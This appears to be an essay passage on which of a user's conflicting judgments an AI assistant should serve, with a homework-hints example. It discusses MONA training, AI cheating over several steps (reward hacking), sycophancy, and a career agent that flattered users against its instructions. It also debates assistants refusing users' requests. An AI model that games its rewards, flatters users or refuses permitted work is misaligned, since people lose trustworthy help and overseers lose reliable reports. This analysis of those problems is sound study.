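| Predicted result if the overseer took over | Would this hint help me get the student through the exam? |
| Predicted result if the AI continues | How useful is this hint likely to be, given that the assistant will carry on? |
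| A stronger predictor's forecast | What does a research team or a prediction market expect? |
| Simulated result with the overseer acting | The teacher tutors a simulated student for the remaining nights |
| Simulated result with the AI acting | The assistant tutors a simulated student for the remaining nights |
| The real result | The teacher waits for the exam |

By this ranking, Wu and colleagues' method is close to the risky end, since the assistant continues the conversation with a simulated user. Jiang and colleagues' method is at the very end. Like MONA, it trains on one reply at a time with a score that includes the future, but unlike MONA, it learns that score from real outcomes, so it creates the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. One MONA experiment supports the ranking. Cheating over several steps came back when the team based approval on how a fixed copy of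 the model completed the task.

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, so it gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would have given that move a low score. Likewise, a homework assistant trained with MONA wouldn't discover an odd but unusually effective sequence of hints unless a teacher could see its promise. The DeepMind team developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. It didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because it thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

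MONA strengthens the case for per-response judgment by giving a reason to train one step at a time even when data on later outcomes are available. But it depends on the overseer's forecasts, which can fail badly when the person judging lacks the relevant facts, as the 200 shoppers showed. The DeepMind team acknowledges that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy within a single reply. But it argues that using foresight would be safer for future systems more capable than people, and that sycophancy should be dealt with in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help in checking replies.

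Developers might be able to use outcomes without rewarding them directly. They could run a trial in which some students get answers and others get hints, compare the exam results, and teach raters what they found. Raters would then make better forecasts, but no reply would earn credit for the exam result of the student who received it. The MONA team similarly suggests that whole research projects could inform the overseer's approval. The protection would weaken if developers repeated the trial with each newly trained assistant and adjusted the raters' instructions to match, because the assistant's own results would gradually become part of its reward.

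## Which of a user's conflicting judgments an assistant should serve

Better forecasts of a reply's effects can't settle every dispute about it. Suppose the student with nightly homework wanted hints on Sunday, asks for a finished answer on Monday, and will wish on Tuesday that they had taken a hint. On all three days, they know how much work a finished answer saves and how much it will hurt them on the exam. They change their mind only about how much the exam should matter. A rater who foresaw every effect would still have to decide which of these judgments to serve.

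### Five views of Monday's request

The simplest view is that the assistant should give the answer, because the student on Monday knows how the evening has gone and is the only one the assistant can ask. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a related theory of rationality, the present-aim theory, on which people's reasons for acting depend on what they want now. However, the student's later self, who will sit the exam, has no say on Monday.

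O'Donoghue and Rabin would favor the student's judgment on Sunday. They count an outcome as better if the person would prefer it before any of the choices arise, when nothing immediate is at stake. This assumes that the extra weight people give the present is an error rather than a preference. One reason to accept this is that the student's judgment on Monday is in the minority. On every earlier night the student wants Monday's reply to be a hint, and on every later night the relief from Monday is over and only the harm remains. O'Donoghue and Rabin chose not to require that the person's judgments at all times agree, because disagreement on a single evening could then rule out almost any improvement.

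But the relief on Monday is real, and a student who was rested on Sunday may have underestimated it because of projection bias. If so, the plan is the mistaken judgment.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid favoring one of a person's conflicting judgments over another. Under their criterion, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances of the choice, including its timing. On Sunday the student chooses to get a hint on Monday, but when Monday comes the student chooses the answer, so the criterion doesn't rank either reply above the other.

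It does yield a judgment of the ten nights as a whole. The table shows the value of three plans to the student, as judged the day before the first night, on the first night, and without present bias.

| Plan | Day before | First night | No present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | −10 | −7 | −20 |
| One answer, then nine hints | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Ten hints | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |

The student prefers ten hints to ten answers both in advance and on the first night, yet would ask for an answer every night. So even someone who favors neither viewpoint can object to an assistant that grants all ten requests. The only options the criterion doesn't rank are ten hints and an answer "just tonight", and the student faces that choice each evening.

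In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden argues that economists who correct for people's biases assume, without good evidence, that each person has an inner rational agent whose true preferences are distorted by psychology. He thinks economists should instead ask what opportunities people have for voluntary exchange, and leave people responsible for what they choose. On this view, the assistant should give a student the finished answer when asked for it. Sugden's argument counts against any company that claims to infer students' true preferences from its logs, since choices alone often can't reveal them. It is less clear how the argument applies to a lock on finished answers, because letting a student set the lock on Sunday gives them an extra option that day but removes one on Monday.

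In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, even if one would choose differently when starting afresh. A resolute student would keep to the plan without a lock. McClennen argued that a person's successive selves gain by cooperating, and in the homework example they do on the first nine nights. On the ninth night, the biased student values two more hints at 1.5 and two more answers at 1, and the gap is wider on earlier nights. On the tenth night, the answer is worth 2 and the hint 1, and no later cooperation remains to protect. Critics of resolute choice ask why anyone should then take the hint.

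Resolute choice is also advice for the student rather than the assistant. A student who asks for the answer on Monday has already stopped being resolute, and an assistant that insists on giving only a hint is imposing a constraint that the student has dropped.

### Is inconsistency a defect?

A standard argument that it is appeals to exploitation. On Sunday, the student would give up as much as 1.5 for a lock on Monday's answers. On Monday, they would give up as much as 1 to have it removed. A company that sold both could collect nearly 2.5 and leave the student with the same answer they would have had without buying either. This works only if the student foresees wanting the answer but doesn't foresee paying to remove the lock. A fully sophisticated student would not buy a lock that is so easy to remove, and a fully naive one would see no need for it.

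Consistent judgments don't guarantee a better outcome for the user, though. A student who is always impatient can plan to get ten finished answers from an assistant, stick to that plan, and learn nothing. A con artist can also take all the money of someone whose judgments are consistent but based on a false belief.

Some reversals are not errors. Someone who was sure at twenty that they would never want children, and who wants them at thirty-five, has abandoned a plan but hasn't necessarily made a mistake at either age. The homework case looks like a defect because the student can predict the reversal, it lasts one evening, it isn't based on any new reason, and it leaves them worse off by the view they hold the rest of the time.

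### Temptation, news and second thoughts

An assistant that has Sunday's plan in its memory and Monday's request on the screen needs some way of telling these cases apart.

| What the student writes on Monday | Likely cause | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm tired, just give me the answer" | Temptation | Still wants hints on Tuesday |
| "The teacher dropped this topic from the exam" | New information | Would have made this exception on Sunday |
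| "I'm leaving the course" | Change of mind | Wants answers on Tuesday too |
| "I've been at the hospital with my father" | New circumstances | Sunday's plan didn't allow for such an evening |

An assistant can usually decide which judgment to serve by asking what the student wants for tomorrow and whether they would have agreed in advance to tonight's exception. Neither question is foolproof, because a tired student can sincerely decide that a topic is unimportant, and the assistant usually can't check what the teacher said. The pattern over many nights is better evidence. If the student asks for the same exception on eight nights out of ten, it has become the routine. Liu and colleagues describe a human mentor who solves one coding problem for a student, then another, and after several requests stops to talk about what it means to learn. The mentor can respond to the pattern without knowing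 what the student was thinking on any one occasion.

Questioning people also has drawbacks. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Harari (2026) analyzed a randomized trial in which some people planned their careers with an agent based on GPT-4o and others answered the same program as a written survey. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful. People faced each decision once in the survey, but the agent asked again when they hesitated, and those it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. This repeated questioning wasn't assigned at random, and people who were doubtful to begin with probably hesitated more. Still, an assistant checking whether a student means what they say should probably ask once and accept the reply.

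### Approval that the assistant helped to create

A student's approval at the end of the semester is weak evidence of which judgment the assistant should have served. The student can look back by then, but the assistant has had months to influence what they care about.

Suppose a semester of finished answers convinces the student that mathematics was never for them, so they now count the exam loss from each answer as 2 instead of 8. Looking back, they score each answer at 4 and each hint at 1, and are glad they took the answers. Had the assistant given hints, the student would still care about mathematics, score an answer at −2, and be glad of the hints. The student would approve of either assistant after using it, so a developer can't use that approval to choose which one to build.

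Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the same problem about severe poverty, where people may say they are content because they have learned not to hope for more. Their satisfaction is sincere, but few readers conclude from this that the poverty does no harm.

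Not all adaptation is like the fox's. A student who gives up mathematics and flourishes as a historian has also come to care less about an exam. A good teacher changes what pupils value, and people are often grateful for it. So the fact that an assistant influenced a preference can't be enough to discredit it, or nobody could endorse an education that changed their values. Nor can a developer simply go back to the student's original values, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, that might hold people to preferences they would have outgrown.

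One proposal, from the philosopher John Christman, is to consider how the preference came about. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted the process that produced it, had they paid attention to that process. The historian could read through a semester of chats and still feel the same, but a student might not after finding that the assistant had answered every doubt with "some people just aren't math people."

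A recent study comes close to this test. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined how people ask chatbots to decide subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. They collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories, and showed each person an analysis of their own use. People were often unaware of how much they had been asking for such verdicts, and went from content to dissatisfied when they found out. However, 52 volunteers are a small and unusual group, and labelling someone's questions as consulting an oracle may itself lead them to think they should be unhappy about it.

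Disapproval after the fact needs the same scrutiny as approval. The people in Harari's trial who came to doubt their career plans might have realized the plans were bad, or a persistent chatbot might have worn down their confidence in good ones.

### Paternalism, and deciding in advance

If neither Monday's request nor later approval settles the matter, someone has to decide what is good for the student, and can then be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, so developers who train for the long term should state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and by which values. Otherwise, a company that trained one assistant for hundreds of millions of people would be imposing a single standard of well-being on all of them.

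Anderson and colleagues defend pushback by comparing the assistant to a parent who refuses a child candy, a therapist who questions a client's story and a mentor who criticizes an idea. The parent is a poor model for an assistant with adult users, because parents have authority that nobody has given to a chatbot. The therapist and the mentor are better models because the people they advise chose them, partly for their willingness to disagree, and can leave. That consent is the main reason their pushback is justified, and the benefit alone would not be enough to justify it.

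What the assistant does also matters. Declining to write out a solution interferes little with the student, who can still solve the problem, ask a friend or open another chatbot. Hiding the option, pretending not to know the answer or passing off a hint as the full solution would be worse, because the student could not then object. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to give a short reason tied to the user's own goals when they push back, and companies to disclose what each mode is trained to maximize.

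The strongest reply to the charge is that users can decide in advance, by turning on a study mode, setting a limit on their use, or leaving a standing instruction such as "only hints on weeknights". An assistant that gives a student only a hint on Monday is then following the student's judgment, not a company's. This reply works only if users choose the restriction themselves. TechRadar's *Not every student has someone at home who can help* describes a ChatGPT feature for teenagers as refusing to give them what they ask for. If a parent, a school or the company switches on such a feature, they have to justify it by the duties adults have toward minors.

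A mode that the user can leave in one click is a weak commitment. When OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, students could turn it off mid-conversation. Such a mode helps a student who would otherwise take the answer out of habit, but a student who wants the answer badly enough will turn it off.

Making the answer slightly harder to get could make a large difference. Tonight the answer is worth 2 to the student and the hint 1, so a delay or extra step would stop them if they rated the inconvenience at more than 1. If the teacher really had dropped the topic from the exam, the answer would be worth 6, and the student would put up with an inconvenience of nearly 5 to get it. In this example, a moderate obstacle stops the student when they are only tempted but not when they have a good reason, and the assistant doesn't have to judge which is the case. Real developers don't know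 these values, however, and the obstacle also inconveniences the student who has just come back from the hospital.

Another design lets users cancel a lock at any time, but the cancellation takes effect the following day. A student who is merely tempted still wants hints for Tuesday and leaves the lock alone, while one who has quit the course cancels it and loses one evening. This delay works well when users change their minds, but badly when they get urgent news.

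### When to hold the user to the earlier choice

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about self-control, considered a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anesthesia during delivery even if she later asks for it. If this is her first child, she knows during labor what the pain is like, which she did not know when she made the request. If it is her third, and she has twice regretted having anesthesia, her request to withhold it has more authority because she made it knowing what she would later want and why.

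Similarly, the student's Sunday instruction deserves the most weight if they had already given in on several evenings, regretted it, and set the limit for evenings like this one. It deserves less if they ticked a box in September without thinking about such evenings.

Psychiatry has a more drastic version, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, in which a person with bipolar disorder agrees while well to accept treatment during a later manic episode, even if they object at the time. The usual justification is that the illness will impair their ability to decide. That doesn't apply to a tired student, who can still decide perfectly well. A better justification here is that the student asked for a service that is useful only if the assistant keeps to it on evenings like Monday's, and an assistant that gives way at the first complaint has not provided that service.

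That argument works for homework because a mistaken refusal does little harm, perhaps an hour's extra work or a lower mark, and the student can get help elsewhere. It fails when a refusal could be dangerous. Suppose someone has asked a chatbot to refuse all conversation after midnight, then writes at two in the morning that they are thinking of killing themselves. They set the limit to prevent late-night chatting and would not have wanted it to apply here, so the assistant should drop it at once. The case for holding someone to an earlier choice gets weaker as the harm from wrongly refusing grows, and as more time passes without the user confirming the choice. When the assistant does enforce that choice, it should say that it is following the user's own instruction and explain how to change it.

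These conditions do not affect most requests. If a user has made no commitment and asks for a finished answer, the assistant should usually give it, perhaps with the offer of a hint, because the request is clear and the assistant can only guess at the user's long-run view.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have published principles that reject pleasing the user as a goal. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions" and to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". These aims conflict on Monday, because the student's deep interest is in learning but the student has decided that they want the answer.

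The constitution partly resolves this by treating reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By that test, Sunday's request for hints counts against giving the answer. The test doesn't settle how long such a statement remains in force, or what Claude should do when the user withdraws it for one night. The result also depends on when the user reflects. A student looking back after a semester of answers may endorse the reliance because it has changed them.

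OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to conflicting judgments. In it, OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. OpenAI says GPT should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had longer to think. It can point out, for example, that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual view as "a decision the user has already made".

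For the student, this means GPT can mention the exam and should then give the answer. OpenAI's position is closer than Anthropic's to serving the present request, though it lets the model first give the user a reason to reconsider. It also avoids some of the trouble with adaptive preferences, since the model never has to act on approval it expects to receive later.

But the student's instruction on Sunday was a decision rather than a prediction, so the warning about predictions doesn't settle which of the student's two conflicting decisions the assistant should follow. According to Newsroom America, the new guidance lets memories and past conversations inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz reads it as adding that this history should not override the details of a request. In the 2025 versions of the Spec, a user's later instruction replaced an earlier one that it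 contradicted, and Mowshowitz finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The student's hints-only rule would therefore probably give way to a contrary request on Monday. It would be more likely to hold in a separate study app whose developer had built it in, because developers' instructions rank above users'.

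Published principles also help users only as far as training gets the model to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith say much the same of Claude. The agent in the career trial had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently. Harari found that it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, though it followed easily checked rules such as a length limit.

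Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Most people already agree that an angry email is worth a second look. A harder example would be a user who tells the assistant on Sunday to give only hints, then revokes that rule on Monday without giving a reason. To include it, OpenAI would have to choose which of the user's two judgments the assistant should follow.
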